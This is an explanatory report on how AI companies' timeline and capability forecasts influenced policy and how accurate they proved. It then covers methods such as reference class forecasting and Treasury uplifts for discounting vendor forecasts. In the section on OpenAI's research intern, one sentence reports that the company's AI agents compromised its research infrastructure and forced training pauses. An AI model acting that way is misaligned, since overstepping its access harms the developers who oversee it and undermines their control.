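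The 50-gigawatt target depended on the forecast date more than the other requests did. A country would try to build that much capacity in under three years only if it believed something important would happen at the end of that period. Faster permits, by contrast, help any data centre or factory waiting for power, and a test for dangerous abilities is worth running on today's models.

Some policy requests depend little on a timeline. In its submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and help with infrastructure, and it stressed competition with China. A government could accept or reject each request without a view on when AGI will arrive. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, and it did not address copyright.

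### A warning to the Senate

In July 2023, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He said existing models could supply some of the steps that are hard to find in textbooks, and future models might fill in the rest. He asked for mandatory testing of new models, a more secure chip supply chain, and funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop better tests.

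In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. Amodei was one of many people who had pressed for testing, so it is hard to tell how much his testimony contributed to the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Testing is useful even if nobody trusts Amodei's date. If the ability arrives early, the tests detect it. If it arrives late, the government has spent a modest sum and testing has taken up some of the companies' time. The date still mattered for when to begin, because an official who believed the danger was 20 years away could reasonably have postponed the rule. Amodei was also asking for a burden on his own industry, which makes it less likely that he exaggerated to win sales. A commercial motive is still possible, because a large company can afford testing more easily than a small rival.

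### The proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, urged Congress to fund a programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This was the report's first recommendation and the largest measure proposed, but it included no date.

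The commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as an average accountant, lawyer and engineer would meet the first threshold but fall well short of the second, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell when the project was finished.

The proposal called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the supplies they needed, which would put their orders ahead of almost everyone else's. It did not estimate the cost. The contracts would therefore have gone to the companies best placed to explain how near AGI was.

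In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin a different project from the one the commission had proposed. He compared the urgency and ambition of this project, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project's. The mission links the department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. It can succeed with ordinary improvements in AI, whereas the commission's proposal made sense only if AGI was close enough for a crash programme to reach it before China did. The commission left out the date, which made that assumption harder to notice.

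### Britain's £45 billion

A savings forecast can enter policy even if it includes no date for AGI. The British government's technology department estimated in its January 2025 *State of Digital Government Review* that full use of digital technology could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. Ministers then used the figure when promoting AI.

The estimate came from the government, not a vendor, and covered much more than AI, including moving services online and replacing paperwork. Like RAND's $81 billion figure for electronic health records, it was an estimate of potential and assumed that public bodies would adopt the technology widely and change how they worked. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that old systems and poor data were obstacles to this. About 28% of central government's systems were out of date in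 2024.

Productivity gains also differ from money saved. In a government trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, about 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or roughly 6% of a 7.5-hour working day. This saves the Treasury money only if departments employ fewer people, and the public benefits only if staff do something useful with the time. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade did not find robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Both trials involved office workers, so they provide little evidence about nurses or police officers, who make up much more of the public sector.

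The government was more cautious when it set budgets. Its June 2025 spending review counted on efficiencies from all sources saving nearly £14 billion a year by 2028–29, less than a third of the £45 billion. Departments that miss their share will have to find the money elsewhere, so those planned savings deserve closer auditing than the larger figure.

### How much each date mattered

One way to judge a date's importance is to move it back ten years and see whether the decision changes. Let *p* be the probability that the technology arrives on time, *E* the measure's net benefit if it does, and *L* its net benefit if the technology comes ten years later. The expected net benefit is

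*p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If *E* and *L* are both positive, the measure is worthwhile whatever the value of *p*. The date is then *supporting* if it affects the best size or start time for the measure, and *decorative* if it doesn't. If *E* is positive and *L* is negative, the date is *decisive*, because the measure is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than −*L*/(*E* − *L*). Suppose that building 50 gigawatts by 2027 would bring a net benefit of $60 billion if powerful AI arrived on time, and a net loss of $40 billion if it came ten years later. Officials would then need to be more than 40% confident in the date to justify building.

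| Measure | Claim about AI | Importance of the date | Case without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flexible EU budget (proposed) | Near human reasoning in 2026 | Decorative | Crises, inflation and changing needs |
| EU gigafactories (bidding open) | A leap towards AGI, undated | Supporting | Less dependence on foreign computing, but perhaps at smaller sites |
| 50 gigawatts by 2027 (not adopted) | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Decisive | Slower building as demand appears |
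| Faster US permits (adopted) | The same | Decorative | Projects already waiting for power |
| Reporting of safety tests (adopted, then revoked) | Help with biological attacks by 2025 or 2026 | Supporting | Tests show when the ability arrives |
| AGI "Manhattan Project" (not adopted as proposed) | AGI within reach, undated | Decisive, though unstated | Ordinary research funding |
| British efficiency savings (in budgets) | £45 billion a year, undated | Decorative | Measured results from trials |

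Some of these ratings are debatable. Someone who thinks Europe has no use for 100,000 chips on one site unless AGI is near would call the date decisive for the gigafactories. The test also covers only the reasons officials gave in public, so it can miss a date's influence on which problems they choose to work on. Still, neither of the measures whose case depended most on AGI being near was adopted in the form its supporters wanted. Whether the governments were right to hold back depends partly on how accurate the companies' forecasts have been.

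## How AI companies' forecasts have turned out

AI companies have mostly been right about what their systems would soon be able to do, or have predicted it a few months too soon. Self-driving car companies were off by years. AI companies' warnings about jobs have been less accurate than their capability forecasts. The forecast that matters most to AGI policy is Anthropic's date for "powerful AI", which has not yet passed.

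### Twelve dated forecasts

The table covers twelve forecasts by AI companies or their heads that officials, journalists or researchers have cited since 2023. Quotation marks show the forecaster's exact words, and everything else is a paraphrase.

The verdicts in this section come from several sources. OpenAI judged one of its own goals in *Research acceleration* (2026). In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research checked a forecast about programming. The technology blog Daring Fireball returned to the same forecast a year after it was made, in *Claim Chowder* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions with results. AI Forecast Ledger, a website with no named author, grades prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The main source on jobs is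 Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), July 2023 | AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Probably met in 2025 | OpenAI's risk rating, reported by Epoch AI |
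| Elon Musk (xAI) | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Late, probably by 3 to 9 months at Anthropic itself | Redwood Research |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" code | March 2026 | Unclear | No agreed measurement |
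| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | "maybe half the development" of one project done by AI | April 2026 | Unclear, because he gave no measure | Nobody |
| Altman, June 2025 | "A lot of jobs will go away" | None stated | Fewer entry-level losses by May 2026 than he expected | Altman |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs | None in Rogelberg's account | He softened it in May 2026 | Not scored |
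| Altman, October 2025 | "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own definition | OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025 | "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open | Nobody yet |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), by May 2026 | AI able to automate most white-collar work | 18 months, so November 2027 at the latest | Open | Nobody yet |

Six of the twelve forecasts have been judged so far. Two came true on time, one came true late, and three did not come true when the forecaster expected. Six forecasts are too few to give a failure rate, and the evidence for the two that came true on time comes from OpenAI's own measurements.

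The biological forecast is the more convincing success, because OpenAI had little reason to confirm a competitor's forecast. In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Under its rules at the start of that year, a model qualified for the high rating if it could give people with basic scientific training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met this bar. Most forecasters in the survey gave the change in rating a probability of only 30%. Amodei's scenario, in which many more people could carry out large attacks, goes beyond meaningful help, so the forecast was only "probably" met.

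### OpenAI's research intern

Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September the company announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

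Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. But part of the definition was already public in March 2026, when Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* described an intern that could handle tasks of a few days. Heaven also called the intern "autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with "under human direction" in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's reading is still defensible, because Altman's original word was "assistant" and most people expect an assistant to need direction.

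The evidence is weaker than the definition because OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long its agents ran. By mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each day people worked, but eight hours of agent work count the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

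OpenAI also used another AI system to classify whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks would take a working day at most, while the definition includes tasks that take several days. The number of experiments per researcher was higher than ever before, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning.

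OpenAI probably does have a system that deserves to be called an intern. It published several facts that weaken its own case, including that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and forced it to pause some training. But no one outside OpenAI has tested the claim. In 2025, an outside body could have chosen 50 three-day research tasks, kept them secret, and then counted how many the system finished in September 2026 with no more help than a human intern gets. Without such a test, a government can't tell how far OpenAI is from the "legitimate AI researcher" due in March 2028. Altman did not define that system in detail either.

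### The share of code written by AI

Amodei's forecast about programming became famous partly because it seemed easy to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, though programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. He said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Within days, a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) had changed "may" to "will".

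The forecast clearly missed its first deadline for the software industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged in 2025 that it was nowhere near coming true. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Redwood Research read the forecast more generously, applying it only to Anthropic. About seven months after Amodei spoke, it estimated that AI wrote around half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared programs. Some teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide share would be closer to 90% than 50% if it included useful single-use scripts. Redwood expected the merged share to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the forecast, which is three to nine months after the last date Amodei gave.

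Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not accept that his forecast had been wrong. He told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and when Benioff asked again, he said it was true "on many teams". Redwood Research objected more to this defence than to the error, and recommends trusting Anthropic's precise written claims over Amodei's remarks in interviews.

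By March 2026 the forecast looked much better. Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, expecting to mock it, but concluded that AI may well have been generating 90% or more of all new lines of code. This is an impression, not a measurement, but the writer's initial skepticism makes it more credible.

A planner would also need to know how much more productive programmers become when AI writes 90% of the code. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the working week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and testing. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and checking its code takes no extra time, the same work takes 64% of the time, and the programmer becomes about 1.6 times as productive. Redwood Research likewise guessed that productivity at Anthropic would less than double. A department that read Amodei's forecast as a 90% cut in the cost of software would have badly overestimated the savings,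 even if the forecast had come true on time.

### Capability, revenue and jobs

Altman's forecast about jobs has been less accurate than most of the technical forecasts. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and had expected more entry-level office jobs to have disappeared by then. The same month Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, suggested that people whose work is 90% automated will expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive.

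The data Rogelberg cites partly support both the warning and the retreat. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May, close to the 124,000 laid off in all of 2025, and several cited AI. But the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long workers from the jobs most exposed to AI stay unemployed. The predicted losses could still come, as Altman himself said.

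Both men had a commercial interest in changing their minds. Their companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion. In 2025, warning about mass unemployment was also a way to advertise how powerful the product was, but by 2026 the same warning might have frightened customers, voters and regulators. Officials therefore can't infer a company's motives solely from whether it predicts many or few job losses.

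AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, so capability is not the only thing that has arrived on time. At the start of 2025, the typical forecaster in Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

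Customers have adopted AI, or at least paid for it, faster than expected, while employment has changed more slowly than the companies feared. Both can be true because revenue measures what buyers spend and is weak evidence of what they gain, and because a firm can use AI to do more work with the same staff. Similarly, American hospitals bought electronic records at about the forecast rate but did not produce the forecast savings.

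In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster on the institute's panel compares AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve but discharges slowly as companies work through one city's regulations after another. He was talking about self-driving cars, and the comparison fits them well. It fits less well for software that anyone can start using immediately, which may be why revenue grew so fast.

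An older set of forecasts shows a similar split. Participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI tests and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

### The outsiders' record

A government that distrusts AI companies' forecasts can ask people with no product to sell, but their forecasts about AI have mostly been less accurate than the companies', with errors in the opposite direction.

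The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checks their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, including whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%.

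Some of this could be bad luck, because events with a probability of 10% do happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, since a better model raises every score, but even if they had been as strongly linked as possible, the chance would have been only 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome.

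The table shows other outside forecasts, including some from LEAP, the institute's regular panel. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize.

| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 tournament | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
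| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | Experts, summer 2025 | 10% | Happened in September 2026 |
| Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, after the first fell | 10% | Happened on 20 November 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts, April and May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 | 2022 tournament | 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters), 0.60 million (experts) | 0.01 million tonnes |

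LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving its first Millennium problem. AI researchers had been even more doubtful. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

The second problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

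Scores on other tests rose almost as quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with software tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Todd, a LEAP panel member who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September.

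The definitions in outsiders' forecasting questions can mislead readers, just as vendors' definitions can mislead buyers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters expected this to happen in December 2035. Alpöge's proof would not count yet, because he worked with Claude and published computer code. Anyone who quoted the 2035 date as a forecast of when AI would be able to do such mathematics would therefore have been misled.

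The forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected at least 32 times as much carbon capture as the world achieved in 2024, and expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Those technologies, like hyperloop, need large machines that somebody has to finance and build. Applying the same discount to all their forecasts of new technology would have improved the ones for carbon capture but made the ones for AI worse.

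### What experts now expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates for AGI than the companies do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that the typical expert put an 80% probability on AGI arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the typical expert's median year was 2050, and the median for superforecasters was 2047. The forecasts define AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

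The condition "if it does arrive by then" is easy to overlook. The typical expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 under that condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives an overall chance of 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is at about 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. An agency that wants the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived should use 2057, and one that worries about early arrival should consider the 20% chance by 2039.

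The panel's forecast of 2050 and Anthropic's of early 2027 differ partly because they use different definitions. Anthropic's "powerful AI" must have the ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, but it can fail at some office jobs and cost any amount to run. The panel's AGI must succeed at every office job at a limited cost. A system could therefore meet Anthropic's definition many years before it met the panel's.

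The panel answered in April and May, before AI had solved any Millennium problem, and its members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. They may well give earlier dates now. Their poor record of predicting AI test scores is only a limited reason to doubt the 2050 forecast, because predicting when AI can replace an accountant takes different knowledge.

### Whether AI belongs with hyperloop

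Todd concludes that most people underestimated AI over the past 18 months and that company leaders were "only a little" too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he writes for readers interested in AGI and has argued since March 2025 that it could come by 2030. But he also scored his own forecasts and reported the misses.

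Heavy discounting would sometimes have done harm. Waymo's forecast of a million trips a day is about four years late so far. A regulator that had added the same delay to Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks would have expected the danger between mid-2029 and mid-2030 and could have put off testing until then, but OpenAI's models crossed the company's own threshold in 2025. However, a labour ministry that had discounted the job forecasts as heavily would have avoided preparing for mass unemployment that had not arrived by mid-2026.

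The sceptics' best evidence is AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of the five settled predictions had come true by September 2026. The Ledger says it logs the "loudest" predictions, and loud predictions tend to be extreme. Only three of the five came from AI companies, and all three were wrong, including Amodei's forecast about code. The one that came true, the Olympiad gold medal, came from a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the companies, and the other failure was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists. The Ledger also uses AI models to check its verdicts, including Grok, which is made by Musk's company xAI.

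Selection also favours the companies. OpenAI announced that it had met its intern goal, but outsiders never hear about the private goals a company missed. The table of twelve forecasts has the same weakness, because it includes only those that somebody thought worth repeating. A fair test would need a list of every dated forecast a company made in a given year, compiled before anyone knew the results. Redwood Research asks AI companies for something close to this, namely regular forecasts for the next three to 12 months with clear scoring rules.

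AI companies' technical forecasts for about a year ahead differ from hyperloop forecasts because people can test the technology. Anyone can buy the AI companies' products and try them, and a computer can check the mathematics they produce, whereas hyperloop's makers never showed that their system worked at speed. Forecasts of AI's effects on savings and employment look more like those made for electronic health records.

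Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to assess, because a good record on short-term forecasts doesn't carry over to them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's accuracy on near-term questions in the 2022 tournament had no consistent connection with their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. AI's skill at mathematics may not extend to other work either. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

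Anthropic's forecast that AI would reach Nobel level by early 2027 comes due in a few months. AI has arguably passed that level in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines. In 2025, Redwood Research thought early 2027 was much too soon and worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a miss. The Redwood author's own median date for fully automating research engineering, a narrower goal, was around the start of 2032. No outside body has agreed to decide whether Anthropic was right.

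## How to discount a vendor's forecast

An agency can correct a vendor's date even when no outside body has agreed to judge it. It needs a list of earlier promises of the same kind and a record of how they turned out. The work has five steps:

1. Restate the vendor's claim as an event that an outsider can check.
2. Choose a reference class of similar past claims.
3. Find out what share of those claims came true, and how late.
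4. Apply these figures to the new claim.
5. Adjust the result for evidence about this vendor and this technology.

Steps 2 to 4 are a version of *reference class forecasting*, a method based on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains how it works for construction costs. The forecaster first looks only at the results of similar projects, not the details of the new one, so the plan's optimism doesn't affect the calculation. The group of similar projects, called the reference class, has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) says that 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to get started.

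### A worked example

Suppose a company tells a city that within three years its software will decide planning applications without a caseworker. The figures in this example are invented.

The city first turns the promise into something it can check. By the end of 2029, the software must decide at least 80% of applications for house extensions with no caseworker involved, and appeals must overturn no more decisions than they do now. The city's auditor will judge whether both conditions have been met. The conditions prevent the company from claiming success by automating only a handful of easy cases or by approving every application.

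The city then finds 20 past claims that a system would take over some kind of public casework in about three years. It should take them from old tenders and contracts, because a list made from memory will contain too many disasters. It should also decide which kinds of claims to include before looking at how they turned out, or officials who like the project will be tempted to leave out the failures.

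Of the 20 claims, 8 never came true. The other 12 came true after slips of 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 years. The probability that the new system arrives within *t* years is

P(arrival by *t*) = (1 − *q*) × *F*(*t*),

where *q* is the share of claims that never come true and *F*(*t*) is the share of the rest that have come true by time *t*. Here *q* is 8/20, or 40%.

| Years from now | Past claims met by then | *F*(*t*) | Probability of arrival |
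|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 42% | 25% |
| 5 | 8 | 67% | 40% |
| 7 | 10 | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 12 | 100% | 60% |

The software has a 10% chance of arriving by the company's own date, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until year seven. Adding the average slip to the company's date would give too early a date, because the average leaves out the eight systems that never came. The 12 systems that did arrive slipped by 2.25 years on average, which would put the date a little after year five, but the chance of having the software by then is only 40%.

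Kahneman's textbook team fits the same formula. About 40% of similar teams had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The chance of finishing within the two years the team expected was therefore close to zero, and the chance of finishing within ten was about 60%.

If vendors had promised delivery in anywhere from one to ten years, the city should record each slip as a multiple of the promised time, since a one-year slip means more on a short project. Recent claims can also distort the figures. A three-year promise made four years ago can't yet have shown a slip of more than a year, so the city can use it for the first two rows of the table but not for the later ones.

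### What the claim itself adds

Sometimes an agency knows how often a kind of technology arrives on time but has no record of what the vendors promised. It can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. The starting probability is called the *prior*, and the updated probability is called the *posterior*.

Suppose the prior is 20%. A vendor whose product will be ready on time says so 90% of the time, and a vendor whose product won't be ready says the same thing 60% of the time. Out of 100 such vendors, 20 will be ready, and 18 of those make the claim. Another 80 will not be ready, and 48 of those make it too. The agency hears 66 claims, of which 18 are true:

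(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66 = 27%.

The claim has raised the probability by seven percentage points. If unready vendors also made it 90% of the time, the posterior would be 0.18/0.90, or 20%, the same as the agency's starting estimate. The agency would be just as likely to hear the claim whether or not the product was going to be ready. The claim's value as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which ready and unready vendors make it. A confident tone or a glossy brochure affects the answer only if unready vendors find it harder to produce than ready ones do.

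The absence of a claim can be more informative than a claim. In the first version of the example, a vendor that makes no claim has only a 6% chance of being ready. Contract penalties also help by discouraging unready vendors from making the claim. If only 10% of them still made it, a vendor that made the claim would have a 69% chance of being ready.

The agency should not count a vendor's promise twice. All 20 cases in the planning example were promises, so the 10% chance of on-time delivery already accounts for the vendor having made one. Raising that figure because the vendor sounds confident would bring back the bias that using those cases removed.

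New evidence, however, can justify changing the estimate. Suppose the city tests the software on old applications and expects 80% of systems that will arrive within four years to pass, compared with 20% of the others. A pass would raise the estimated chance of arrival within four years from 25% to 57%. The fifth step should likewise give a reason for every number. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises forecasters to depart from the class only on strong evidence that the project is better or worse than past ones.

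*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out another version of the method in five steps. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average of the class. The less reliable such estimates have been, the further it should move. If similar systems took six years on average and an expert thinks this one will take three, a correlation of 0.3 between past estimates and results would give a corrected estimate of about five years. With the correlation of 0.77 that Buehler and colleagues found among thesis students, the corrected estimate would be 3.7 years.

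### The British Treasury's uplifts

Many agencies have no records to build a class from. The British Treasury gives them ready-made percentages, called *uplifts*, to add to their estimates. *The Green Book* allows these percentages only if an organisation has no record of its own past errors. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists these starting values:

| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost | Cost uplift to aim for by contract award |
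|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment, software and leading-edge projects | 54% | 200% | 10% |

Most vendor forecasts belong in the last row. With that row's adjustments, a three-year software project priced at £10 million becomes a £30 million project that takes about four years and seven months. The starting values are averages of past overruns, so a project can easily exceed them, even though the Treasury calls them "upper bounds".

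The record system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs provides a rough test. The department's 2019 estimate of $16.1 billion was 57% below the latest figure for installation. Adding 200% to the estimate would have given $48.3 billion, 30% above the latest figure.

The table is old, and some of it rests on little evidence. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald produced the figures in 2002 from 50 projects, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier note that only 13 of these were non-standard civil engineering. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) still uses that row, adding 66% to a £100 million project. The guidance has no figure for benefits, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data. Officials are instead supposed to work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, and how likely that is. The uplifts also make no allowance for systems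 that are never delivered.

Officials may reduce an uplift as they deal with risks. In the Treasury's example, the team spends £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The estimate falls from £166 million to £146 million, made up of £110 million plus a remaining uplift of £36 million. This is reasonable if the risk has gone, but nobody can know that at the planning stage. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say such reductions deserve suspicion. On the Edinburgh tram, for example, the project's own risk analysis put the likely overrun at no more than 15%, with 90% confidence, but the tram ended up 52% over its estimate after inflation.

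Edinburgh was warned in 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for one of the city's tram lines on behalf of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million. Using separate uplifts that Flyvbjerg had helped develop for the Department for Transport, Arup calculated that the promoter needed to add 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. A 50% chance required £357 million.

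### Whether the uplifts worked

The best evidence favours the method. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 British transport projects approved after the uplifts became compulsory in 2003 with the 50 earlier projects in Mott MacDonald's study. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Park also examined 68 American projects from the same period that were planned without the method. The British government aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of its projects did so. The American authorities aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

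The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which tend to overrun less than other construction, while the earlier group covered public procurement in general. Park measured overruns from when officials approved construction, but according to the Treasury's guidance, Mott MacDonald's averages for conventional projects came from an earlier planning stage, when estimates are less certain. Park also left out cancelled projects. The American comparison avoids the first two problems and shows a smaller difference. With both countries' budgets set at the 70% level, British projects finished 5% under on average and American ones 8% over. Among roads alone, the gap was not quite statistically significant.

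The uplifts corrected the average without making individual forecasts precise. Half of the British projects came in at least 4.8% under budget, and the worst was 176% over. An agency with many projects can use the savings on some to cover the overruns on others, but a town buying one system has no other projects to offset an overrun.

Other research on reference class forecasting is mixed. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared several forecasting methods on data from real projects and found that reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, argues that the method is inaccurate for very large public projects. Outsiders cannot easily check the Department for Transport's later research. The *Peer review of optimism bias research report* reports that its reviewers could not repeat the analysis because the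 data were confidential.

### NASA's 70% rule

NASA adds a reserve that depends on each project's own risks. In 2009, it introduced an analysis of the *joint confidence level*, which NASA (2012) defines as the probability that a project will meet both its cost target and its finish date. NASA normally plans and budgets projects at the 70% level, and officials must justify anything lower, according to GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration's Schedule Management Handbook*. If cost and schedule were unrelated, a project would need an 84% chance of meeting each target to have a 70% chance of meeting both.

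To calculate the level, the project team lists every task with its duration and cost. Some costs, such as salaries, grow with each day of delay, and others are fixed. The team gives each figure a range and adds specific risks with their probabilities. A computer then simulates the project many times with different values and counts how often the project finishes on time and within budget.

Nearly all of these numbers come from the people running the project, so the result can look objective even though it depends on their judgement. NASA's inspector general examined nine projects closely and found significant weaknesses in the scheduling, risk assessment and cost estimates of five.

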